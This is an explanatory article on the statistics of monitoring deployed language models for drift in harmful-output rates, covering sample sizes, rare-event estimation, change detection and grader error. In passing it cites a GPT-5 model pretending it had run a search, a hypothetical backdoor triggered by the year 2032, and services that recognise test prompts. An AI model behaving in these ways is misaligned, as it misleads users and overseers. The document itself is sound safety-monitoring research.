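As the baseline rate p0 falls, the minimum detectable drift gets smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the baseline. This is because the noise in the observed share is roughly proportional to √p0, which falls more slowly than p0.

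Whether to measure a rise in absolute or relative terms depends on what the operator wants to prevent. A rise of 0.2 percentage points in the harmful-output rate harms the same number of extra users whether the baseline is 10% or 1%, although by the formula, detecting it takes 139,000 samples at 10% and 15,300 at 1%. But a provider whose model gives dangerous chemistry help once in 10,000 requests is likely to worry about a doubling, which is a rise of only 0.01 percentage points.

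An operator can use simulation to estimate the minimum detectable drift when no simple formula covers the evaluation's design. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026), in *How Many Samples Do We Need?*, present sk-power, a free Python library that simulates an evaluation many times and estimates the smallest effect the evaluation would detect. They say that many evaluations in language processing have too little statistical power, which leads researchers to overstate improvements.

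### Counting harmful outputs instead of samples

A simple rule follows from writing the drift as δ = r × p0. Multiplying the sample size by p0 gives the number of harmful outputs that the sample would contain if nothing had changed:

n × p0 = 6.18 × (1−p0)/r²

When the baseline is low, 1−p0 is close to 1, so the expected number of harmful outputs has to be about 6.2/r². This is 620 for a relative drift of 10%, 155 for 20% and 25 for 50%, whether the baseline is 1% or one in a million. At a baseline of 10%, the required number is a tenth lower.

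The rule follows from how much the count of harmful outputs varies by chance. If a sample contains λ harmful outputs on average, the count typically varies by about √λ. A relative drift of r adds rλ to the average count, which is r√λ standard deviations, and this must be 2.49 for the test.

The baseline then determines only how many outputs the operator must label to collect that many harmful ones. In Williams and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 5.0 of every 100,000 turns. Detecting a one-fifth rise in that rate would take 155/0.00005, or about 3.1 million, graded turns. This is more than twice the 1.3 million conversations they analysed across four models.

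The rule also shows when the normal approximation is safe. The distribution of a count of rare events has a longer tail towards high values, with a skewness of about 1/√λ. At the sample size given by the formula, λ is 6.2/r², so the skewness is about 0.4r. For a relative drift of 10% it is 0.04, which is negligible. For a doubling it is 0.4, and the normal approximation is inaccurate in the tail, where the alarm threshold lies. A small budget causes the same problem. In the last two rows of the previous table, the sample contains 10 harmful outputs or fewer on average, and the formula's results are too optimistic.

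### The Poisson limit

The normal limit assumes a fixed baseline rate as the sample grows. Grama and Nussbaum (2001), in *Asymptotic Equivalence for Nonparametric Regression*, prove a more general version for yes-or-no data in which the rate p may vary smoothly over time. Their theorem requires p to stay away from 0 and 1, so that the Fisher information 1/(p(1−p)) stays below a fixed bound. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has a Fisher information of about 100,000 per label, so the theorem is little use as a guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

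For rare harms a different limit is more accurate. Let the baseline shrink as the sample grows, so that the expected number of harmful outputs, λ = n × p0, stays the same. The probability of exactly k harmful outputs then approaches

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution with mean λ. After a relative drift of r, the count is Poisson with mean λ(1+r). The whole sample thus reduces to one Poisson count, just as it reduced to one normal observation under LAN.

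Le Cam proved a bound on the error of the Poisson approximation. If the labels are independent, the absolute differences between the true and Poisson probabilities, summed over all possible counts, total less than twice the sum of the squared probabilities of harm. For 100,000 outputs that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the bound is 0.002. It holds even when the probability of harm varies between outputs, so the approximation still works for a mixture of safer and riskier prompts, as long as no single prompt is very likely to produce harm.

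The log-likelihood ratio in the Poisson problem is K log(1+r) − rλ, where K is the count. It increases with K, so the best test still raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. For small r and large λ, the approximation used to derive LAN gives r(K−λ) − r²λ/2, which is the LAN expansion with r√λ in place of h√I. The two limits therefore agree when the drift is small and there are many harmful outputs.

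The LAN formula and the exact Poisson test disagree for large relative changes. To detect a doubling, the LAN formula calls for enough samples to expect 6.2 harmful outputs at the baseline rate. With 6 expected, the exact test needs a threshold of 11 to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, and a model with twice the baseline rate reaches that threshold only 65% of the time. With 10 expected, the threshold is 16. An unchanged model reaches it 4.9% of the time and a model with twice the rate 84% of the time, so the test has more than the required power. At a baseline of 10 per 100,000, expecting 10 harmful outputs takes 100,000 samples, compared with about 62,000 from the LAN formula.

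| Relative drift | Expected harmful outputs, LAN formula | Smallest number that gives an exact test 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 618 | about 650 |
| 20% | 155 | about 170 |
| 50% | 25 | about 30 |
| 100% (doubling) | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| 200% (tripling) | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Two approximations come close to the exact figures without a computer search. The first, NIST's formula with the continuity correction, gives 9.0 expected harmful outputs for a doubling. The second relies on the transformation 2 arcsin√p, which Grama and Nussbaum use to turn yes-or-no data into normal data with constant variance. Replacing the drift with the change in the transformed rate gives n = 6.18/(2 arcsin√p1 − 2 arcsin√p0)². For a doubling of a low rate, this also gives 9.0 expected harmful outputs.

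An exact test's power can fall as the sample size grows, because the test's threshold must be a whole number. At a baseline of 10 per 100,000, increasing the sample from 100,000 to 101,000 raises the threshold from 16 to 17 and lowers the power against a doubling from 84% to 79%, so it is worth calculating the exact power for several sample sizes near the planned one.

The exact calculation also corrects the last two rows of the budget table. With 10,000 samples and a baseline of 0.1%, the rate has to rise by 92% for an exact test to have 80% power, whereas the formula gives a rise of 79%. With the same number of samples and a baseline of 0.01%, the expected count is one harmful output, and the test raises an alarm at 4 or more. The rate then has to reach about 0.055%, more than five times the baseline, whereas the formula gives 0.035%.

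When the baseline is also an estimate, the operator can use an exact test based on the total number of harmful outputs in both samples. If the samples are the same size and the harm rate has not changed, each harmful output is equally likely to have come from either one. The operator can therefore treat each as a fair coin toss, with heads meaning it came from the new sample, and calculate the probability of getting at least as many heads as were observed. For example, if the baseline sample had no harmful outputs, the new sample needs at least five to raise an alarm at the 5% level. Five heads in a row have a probability of 3.1%, while four have a probability of 6.3%.

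### What a sample without harmful outputs establishes

An operator who finds few or no harmful outputs can still state a range for the rate. The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply it to a model's replies to a fixed prompt in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the rate at which the probability of getting the observed count or fewer is 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of getting the observed count or more is 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the sample size.

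A one-sided confidence interval puts the whole 5% in one tail. Checking whether its lower limit is above the baseline is equivalent to the exact test for a rise. If the baseline is 10 per 100,000, then 16 harmful outputs in 100,000 give a lower limit of 10.04 and raise an alarm, while 15 give a limit of 9.25 and do not.

If no output in a sample is harmful, the lower limit on the rate is zero. The upper limit comes from the probability that n independent outputs are all harmless, which is (1−p)^n at rate p. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n. So after n samples without a harmful output, the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. The upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.

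*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), which uses language models to turn written requirements into formal engineering models, gives a typical example. All 604 test cases ended without errors, so the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.5%. According to the paper, this limit applies only to cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models.

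Much lower limits require far more samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, consider models that should succeed 99.999% of the time. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

A sample large enough to bound a risk can still be too small to reliably detect a change in it. Suppose the harmful-output rate was known to be 1 in 100,000, and the operator labels 300,000 new outputs. At that rate, the expected count of harmful outputs is 3, and the exact test raises an alarm at 7 or more. If the rate has doubled, the expected count is 6, and the test raises an alarm only 39% of the time.

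Ratios of small counts also make changes look larger than the evidence supports. To avoid dividing by zero, Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the share K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1). If one sample of 200,000 contains no harmful outputs and the next contains two, the smoothed rates are 0.25 and 1.25 per 100,000. That is a fivefold rise, but by the coin-toss test, both harmful outputs would fall in the second sample a quarter of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

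A new kind of harm is easier to detect than a small rise in an old one, because its baseline is close to zero. Williams and colleagues calculated a threshold for new types of misbehaviour in their study of GPT-5.4:

1. They assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample.
2. They allowed for up to 10 new types and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each type.
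3. A type has to appear 20 times on average for the probability of fewer than 10 appearances to be as low as 0.5%.
4. In about 700,000 conversations, 20 appearances correspond to a rate of 2.86 per 100,000.

The exact binomial distribution gives this threshold without a normal approximation. However, the threshold depends heavily on the first assumption. The one new type of misbehavior they knew of in the GPT-5 series was fairly common: the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

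### Estimating rates too low to count

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the problem of estimating such rates in small language models. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains that a rare failure can become much more common when a model's inputs change. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

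The smallest drift that an estimate of this kind can detect depends on its relative standard error, s (the standard error divided by the rate). The minimum detectable relative drift is about 2.49 × s when the baseline is known, and about 3.5 × s when comparing two equally precise estimates. Detecting a rise of one fifth therefore takes a relative standard error of 8%, or 5.7% in each of two estimates. An estimate within a factor of three of the truth may be good enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it cannot detect a small rise.

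**Importance sampling.** In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generate replies from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to the original's activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so a reply that the unsafe version produces 50 times as often counts as one fiftieth. The weighted average has the correct expected value, and it is precise if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful replies as the original.

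The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Small drifts are still hard to detect. With a 20-fold reduction, 500 samples are about as informative as 10,000 ordinary ones, which would include one harmful reply on average. Detecting a doubling with 10 expected harmful replies would take about 5,000 samples for the one prompt, and detecting a rise of one fifth would take about 85,000. Even the ordinary estimates that Angell and colleagues used as a reference are too rough to detect small changes. If 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.48 to 1.8 per thousand, almost a factor of four.

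Importance sampling could have an advantage in comparing two versions of a model. An operator with both sets of weights could calculate the probability of the same replies under each version, so part of the sampling error would cancel. Angell and colleagues did not test such a comparison. It would miss new harm if the update made the model produce harmful replies that the unsafe version rarely generates. Outside users of a commercial service cannot apply the method because it needs the model's weights.

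The method gives a probability for only one prompt, and small changes in wording can greatly change that probability. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The harmful-output rate for a population of prompts is the average of these probabilities, so a few wordings can account for most of it. An operator would therefore have to sample many prompts as well as many replies.

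**Splitting** breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common, and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. Suppose an event with a probability of one in a million has three stages, each with a probability of 1%. In the ideal case, 10,000 samples at each stage estimate that stage's probability with a relative standard error of 10%, and the product of the three estimates has a relative standard error of about 17%. Those 30,000 samples could detect a relative drift of roughly 43% from a known baseline, which would take about 34 million samples with ordinary sampling.

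*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting, with rising levels of a score as the stages, to estimate the probability that a model ranks a particular token first. These probabilities range from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. The paper reports that importance sampling over the prompts often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, and so estimates their probability as zero. A monitor with this fault could report zero both before and after a tenfold rise in the true rate.

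*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to partly written replies. The method periodically moves the sampling budget towards the beginnings that seem most likely to lead to the harmful outcome. The original model writes all the text, so there is no need to build an unsafe version. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) extends the idea to agents that carry out long sequences of actions, using intermediate milestones as the stages.

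The precision of splitting depends on how well the stages or scores track progress towards the harm. If an update opens a different route to the same harm, stages chosen for the old model may track progress poorly in the new one. The operator would have to check how much the estimate varies between repeated runs on each version before treating a difference between versions as drift.

**Guaranteed bounds.** Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower limit on the probability of harm that has no sampling error. They treat all possible replies to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and use the model's internal activations to search first where harm looks likely. They add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, because it covers only part of the tree.

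The search often finds a lower limit above zero where ordinary sampling finds no harm, but the lower and upper limits are far apart. For a request for bomb ingredients, with a keyword list as the test for harm and a budget of 1,000 tokens, one setting of Llama 3.2 3B had a lower limit of 4 in 10 million. The upper limit, from a Clopper–Pearson interval, was 5.2%. To prove a rise this way, the new model's lower limit would have to exceed the old model's upper limit, so the rate could rise by a factor of 100,000 while the two ranges still overlap. A rise in the lower limit alone does not show drift, because the limit also rises when the search runs longer or happens to go better.

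**Extrapolation.** In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate the highest elicitation probability among the prompts in a much larger deployment. A prompt's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They measure p for each test prompt and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it, for example using a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 100,000.

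They tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. In 72% of cases, its forecast of the worst prompt's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). In a smaller experiment that measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, the average error was a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 on the same scale). Such forecasts are useful for anticipating failures that a small test would miss, but even an error of a factor of 1.5 is larger than the rise of one fifth in the running example.

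The forecasts also assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A forum post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, adds that the pattern may depend more on how harmful a dataset's prompts are than on how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. If so, a forecast could change because the prompts changed, even if the model stayed the same.

Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest observed elicitation probability as a live measure of how close a deployed model is to an unwanted behaviour. This could give early warning of a change in the worst cases, even if the average harmful-output rate barely changes. But the measure depends on a few extreme prompts, so an operator would first have to measure how much it varies between samples of prompts when the model is unchanged.

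## Choosing prompts and measurements that reveal more per sample

The sample sizes so far apply when the operator records only whether each output is harmful. The limit from LAN also applies to other measurements, such as the first token of a reply, a severity score or the token probabilities. With some of these, the operator can detect a change in the model from far fewer samples.

Suppose an update raises the harmful-output rate from 1% to 1.2% and also raises the share of replies that open with "Sure" from 50% to 55%. Detecting the update takes about 15,300 outputs using harm labels, but only about 620 (6.18 × 0.25/0.05²) using the openings.

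Merging outcomes can lose information but never add it. In the earlier formula for token probabilities, two tokens with probabilities p and q that shift by a and b contribute a²/p + b²/q. Merged into one outcome, they contribute (a+b)²/(p+q), which is never larger and is equal only if both probabilities change by the same proportion. A harm label merges all possible outputs into two outcomes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) likewise point out in *Model Equality Testing* that two models can differ while passing automatic pass/fail checks equally often.

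### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Chauvin and colleagues use LAN to work out which prompts are most sensitive to a change in the model. The answer depends on the temperature, τ, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The model gives every token a score, called a logit. It then divides the logits by τ, exponentiates them and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the token probabilities. At a low temperature, the model almost always chooses the token with the highest logit. But on a border input, a prompt where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, the choice between them stays random however low the temperature is.

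Take a prompt with two plausible first tokens, with probabilities p and 1−p, and an update that moves their logits apart by u. For a small u, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one reply is

p(1−p) × u²/τ²

Theorem 3.3 gives the limit of this ratio as the temperature τ approaches zero. With a tie, p stays at one half, so the ratio is u²/(4τ²) and grows without limit. Without a tie, the ratio goes to zero, because the probability of the second token shrinks roughly as e^(−g/τ), where g is the gap between the logits, and this falls much faster than τ². The theorem requires the update to move the tied logits by different amounts, which Chauvin and colleagues show is true for almost every direction in which the weights could change.

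The following figures give the number of replies the best test needs for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate when an update moves the two logits apart by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tokens tied | Logits one unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247,000 | 314,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 13.6 million |
| 0.01 | about 25 | about 10⁴⁴ |

Exact ties should almost never occur between real numbers, but Chauvin and colleagues found many. They attribute them to the rounding of logits to limited precision and to small random variations in how servers process identical requests. Their procedure for finding and using border inputs has four steps:

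1. Send many very short prompts to the model, three times each, at the lowest available temperature.
2. Keep the prompts that produce more than one first token. Three tries per prompt is the cheapest number unless over three quarters of the candidates are border inputs.
3. Send each of these prompts 50 more times to record which tokens normally appear.
4. At each later check, send the prompts again and report a change if a token appears in one set of replies but not in the other.

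The rule in step 4 needs more than a few replies per check. With two equally likely tokens, three new replies all show the same token a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far the new token frequencies were from the old ones, averaged this distance over five prompts and compared the average with a threshold. Each check took 15 replies.

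They first tested the method on nine open models, which they altered by fine-tuning, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to them. They scored each method by its ROC AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Border inputs reached 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best method that uses only the model's text reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border inputs scored 0.87 even after a single step of fine-tuning.

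Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days, which filters out brief fluctuations but delays confirmation by four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. The hosting company Together AI's changelog confirms one of the changes, a redirection of requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Two others may be related to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model. The remaining five have no public explanation.

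The method doesn't work on every endpoint. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, 73% to 78% had at least one border input, depending on how many prompts the researchers tried and whether they included models that reason before answering. Border inputs are also specific to a model, and Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that an operator may have to find new ones after each change.

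### Using token probabilities or longer replies

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. These describe part of the model's distribution, whereas a sampled token is one random draw from it. They still vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches and the rest of the batch affects the arithmetic.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by some of the same researchers, averages out this variation. It sends the single letter "x" several times, averages each candidate token's log-probability, and compares the averages with those from an earlier date. To judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, it mixes the two sets of replies, randomly splits them into two new sets many times, and recalculates the difference each time.

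On altered versions of five open models, this method had an ROC AUC of 0.915 and would cost $0.14 a year for hourly checks. Asking the models 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332 a year. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made by low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does. This method also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

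Gao and colleagues developed model equality testing, which needs only text. The user collects replies to about 25 prompts from both a reference model and the service under test, then counts how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If the models differ, replies from different sources agree less often than replies from the same source. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower numerical precision and watermarking. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

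In the same comparison of altered models, *Log Probability Tracking* found that model equality testing had an ROC AUC of only 0.670, at $146 a year. Part of this weakness came from the settings. Model equality testing at temperature zero was the text-only method that reached 0.88 for $67 in the border-input experiments, although the two studies used different sets of models.

A newer test uses very simple prompts. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. How often a model picks each option helps to identify it, because these frequencies differ between models. With five such prompts and 250 requests, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings in which one model replaced another. For the four models whose costs they analysed, a test cost less than five cents.

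### A changed model may be no more harmful

These methods show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more harmful. A distance between two distributions has no sign, so an update that makes a model safer can set off the same alarm as one that makes it more dangerous. Some alarms have nothing to do with the model's weights. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitoring system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Miao and colleagues found that changing settings could trigger their test even when the model was the same.

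The size of the change isn't a reliable guide either. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between the outputs of pairs of Llama endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. Distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy differences (R² = 0.392), and some pairs produced very different text but had similar accuracy. They did not compare distance with harm, but there is no reason to expect a closer link for behaviour that occurs in one reply out of a hundred.

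The harmful-output rate can also rise because users' inputs change, even if the model stays the same. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures in AI systems, lists such shifts separately from unannounced updates by the provider. Suppose 10% of an assistant's prompts are risky and produce harmful outputs 9.1% of the time, while the rest do so 0.1% of the time. The overall rate is 1%. If the risky share grows to 12.2%, the overall rate rises to 1.2%, but a test that always sends the same prompts won't detect the increase.

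### More information from each harm test

An operator can also make the harm test itself more efficient. Each way of doing so relies on an assumption about where the extra harm will appear.

A grader can score how harmful each output is instead of labelling it harmful or not. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the worst 1% count as harmful. If an update shifts the whole distribution upwards so that 1.2% count as harmful, the average score rises by 0.069 standard deviations. Detecting the shift takes about 1,300 scores, compared with 15,300 labels.

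This saving disappears if only the worst outputs change. Suppose the update instead makes one output in 500 worse by three standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. The average then rises by only 0.006 standard deviations, and detecting the rise takes about 172,000 scores. An operator who uses severity scores should therefore still count the outputs above the harm threshold.

In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) compare the whole distribution of toxicity scores instead of the average. They send the same prompts to an old and a new model and score each reply with an automatic classifier. A small neural network learns from earlier scores to tell the two models apart, and the test measures how well it does on the next ones. They tried the test on three open models and on versions fine-tuned to undo their safety training.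 With up to 2,000 samples, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, while fewer than 5% of comparisons between identical models gave a false alarm.

The test also has a tolerance setting, so the operator can ignore differences below a chosen size. Richter and colleagues set it to the difference they measured when they ran the same model with different sampling settings. The test still flagged all five models they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, and these had become more toxic. However, the test flags a fall in toxicity as well as a rise, so the operator has to check the direction afterwards. It also needs a usable scorer, which may not exist for behaviour such as deception.

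**Stratified sampling** divides prompts into types and labels more outputs from the risky ones than their share of traffic would suggest. The operator then weights each type's harmful share by the type's share of traffic, so the total still estimates the overall rate. If type j has traffic share wⱼ, rate pⱼ and nⱼ labels, the variance of the estimate is the sum over all types of

wⱼ² × pⱼ(1−pⱼ)/nⱼ

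For a fixed number of labels, this sum is smallest when nⱼ is proportional to wⱼ√(pⱼ(1−pⱼ)). In the example with 10% risky prompts, about half the labels should come from those prompts. Detecting a rise in the overall rate from 1% to 1.2% then takes about 5,100 labels, a third of the usual number.

Splitting the labels equally between risky and ordinary prompts makes a rise in harm harder to detect in unexpected places. Ordinary prompts make up 90% of traffic but get only half of the labels, so each harmful output among them counts nine times as much as one from a risky prompt. At the old rate, the operator expects only two or three harmful outputs among the ordinary prompts it labels. If the whole rise came from ordinary prompts, the test's power would fall from 80% to roughly 70%. Labelling only risky prompts would take even fewer labels, about 1,300 if all the extra harm arose there, but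 the operator would learn nothing about ordinary prompts.

With stratified sampling, the operator also has to decide which traffic shares to use as weights when traffic changes. Keeping the old shares shows whether the model has become more harmful on a fixed mix of prompts, while using the current shares shows whether users are receiving more harmful outputs.

**Prompts near the refusal boundary** get a harmful answer about half the time and a refusal otherwise. Educational testing uses a similar idea, because a question that a student is almost certain to get right or wrong reveals little about the student's ability. *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* (Kim, Ahn and Min, 2025) proves that always choosing the question with the most Fisher information is the best strategy in the long run for a broad class of yes-or-no models. In the standard logistic model,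 that is the question the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

To apply this to refusals, suppose an update raises the log-odds of a harmful answer, log(p/(1−p)), by the same amount on every prompt. A rise from 1% to 1.2% increases the log-odds by 0.184. On a prompt at the boundary, the same increase raises the rate from 50% to 54.6%, which takes about 730 replies to detect.

Real updates may not affect all prompts equally. Safety training could change the borderline prompts and leave the blatant ones alone, or the reverse, so a result at the boundary doesn't translate directly into an overall rate. The approach also doesn't suit harms that involve no refusal, such as flattery. If the operator picks prompts that gave 5 harmful replies out of 10, some will have reached that count by luck, and their rates will seem to change when the operator samples them again. The baseline therefore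 has to come from fresh replies collected after the prompts are chosen.

### A change alarm followed by a harm test

It works well to check every hour or day whether the model has changed, and to run a full harm test when it has. *Log Probability Tracking* recommends its method as a cheap first check that prompts closer investigation. The harm test is worthwhile even if nobody suspects more harm, because, as Abraham and Bucknall argue, a silent update weakens the connection between a published evaluation and the system in use.

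The number of labels saved depends on how often the alarm goes off. A weekly harm test with 15,300 labels takes about 796,000 labels a year. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the border-input study found about 2.4. At those rates, testing only after an alarm takes 13,000 to 37,000 labels a year. But some services change too often for this to work. Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of one model on the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm in November 2025, while checks of the same model on its developer's own service never did.

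The operator has to collect the baseline before the alarm, because the old model may be unavailable afterwards. The design also misses a harmful update if either stage misses it. If the alarm catches 90% of harmful updates and the harm test has 80% power, the design detects about 72% of them.

Besides harm from changed traffic, the design would miss several kinds of change in the system:

- **Changes that the test prompts don't reach.** In 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot ran with altered system prompts on the social network X on three occasions. Checks of the developer's separate programming interface could have missed them. A service can also route requests by their content, or recognise test prompts and send them to the original model.
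- **Narrow changes.** A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, may leave the replies to ordinary prompts almost unaltered. Richter and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own test, so the second stage could miss it too.
- **Gradual changes.** In its live deployment, the log-probability method compared each day's responses with those of the day before. A series of small updates could add up to a large change without any one of them setting off the alarm. Comparing with a fixed baseline, as Leshin and colleagues do, avoids this.

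An operator can cover part of this gap by also running harm tests on a fixed schedule, using prompts sampled from current traffic. Four such tests a year would add about 61,000 labels, and the total would still be at most about an eighth of what weekly testing requires. A rise in harm that the alarm missed could last up to three months before the next scheduled test.

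## When the grader makes mistakes

The sample sizes so far assume that every label is correct. But a person, a classifier or a language model has to label each output, and many are hard to judge. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a question about drug dosage, which is harmless in intent but carries a high risk of unintended harm. Graders can also disagree, as GPT-5 and the two research assistants did about the delusional conversations.

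### How grading errors multiply the sample size

A grader's sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it flags a harmful output. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it passes a harmless one, so 1−Sp is its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. (The false-alarm rate α is different, because it concerns the test for drift and not single outputs.) If the harmful-output rate is p, the share of outputs that the grader flags is

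q = Se·p + (1−Sp)(1−p)

When p rises by δ, the first term grows by Se·δ and the second shrinks by (1−Sp)·δ. The flagged share therefore rises by only (Se + Sp − 1)δ. A flag is still a yes-or-no outcome, so the usual sample-size formula applies, with q in place of the baseline rate and this smaller drift in place of δ. Dividing the result by the sample size for a perfect grader gives the grading-error factor:

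q(1−q) / ((Se + Sp − 1)² × p(1−p))

Missing some harmful outputs increases the required sample size relatively little. If a grader never flags a harmless output, the sample size needed for a rare harm grows by a factor close to 1/Se, where Se is the share of harmful outputs the grader catches. Kaplan tested a classifier on medical advice known to be correct or harmful. The classifier labelled every correct answer safe and caught 77% of the harmful ones, which would mean a factor of about 1.3.

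False positives increase the required sample size far more when harm is rare, because nearly all outputs are harmless and the grader can wrongly flag any of them. When the harmful-output rate p is small, grader errors multiply the sample size by roughly (Se + (1−Sp)/p) / (Se + Sp − 1)², where Se is the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The effect of false positives therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the false-positive rate, 1−Sp, to p. If one output in a thousand is harmful, a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the sample size by about 11, even when the grader catches all the harm.

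A small validation set can't rule out a false-positive rate of that size. Kaplan's check covered 200 questions, and by the rule of three, 200 correct answers only show that the false-positive rate is below 1.5%. That uncertainty hardly matters for models that give harmful advice half the time, as some of Kaplan's did.

### The cost of a 1% false-positive rate

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a grader that Anthropic has run on live conversations since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short hidden instruction, and Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate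 of 1%, the method catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

These figures show what error rates a deployed grader can have, but they are not a sensitivity and specificity for harmful outputs. The reference is another classifier, which also makes mistakes, and the label applies to potentially harmful conversations, including those in which Claude refused. The table below uses the figures for a hypothetical grader of outputs with Se = 0.78 and Sp = 0.99. It gives the sample sizes needed to detect a rise of one fifth from a known baseline.

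| Harmful-output rate | Flags that are correct | Grading-error factor | Samples, perfect grader | Samples, this grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.5 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 44% | 3.0 | 15,300 | 45,300 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 18 | 154,000 | 2.8 million |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 168 | 1.55 million | 260 million |

At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 outputs contain 100 harmful ones. The grader flags 78 of these, along with 999 harmless outputs. If the rate rises by a fifth, the number of flags goes up by about 15, while chance alone moves it by about 33. A perfect grader would flag 20 more outputs after the same rise, while chance would move its count by 10.

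Raising the grader's threshold for flagging an output can therefore make it better at detecting drift, even if it misses more harm. Suppose the operator raises the threshold until sensitivity drops to 50% and the false-positive rate to 0.05%. At a harmful-output rate of 0.1%, the factor falls from 18 to 4. This threshold would be a poor choice for catching individual offenders, so the same grader may need one threshold for enforcement and another for monitoring.

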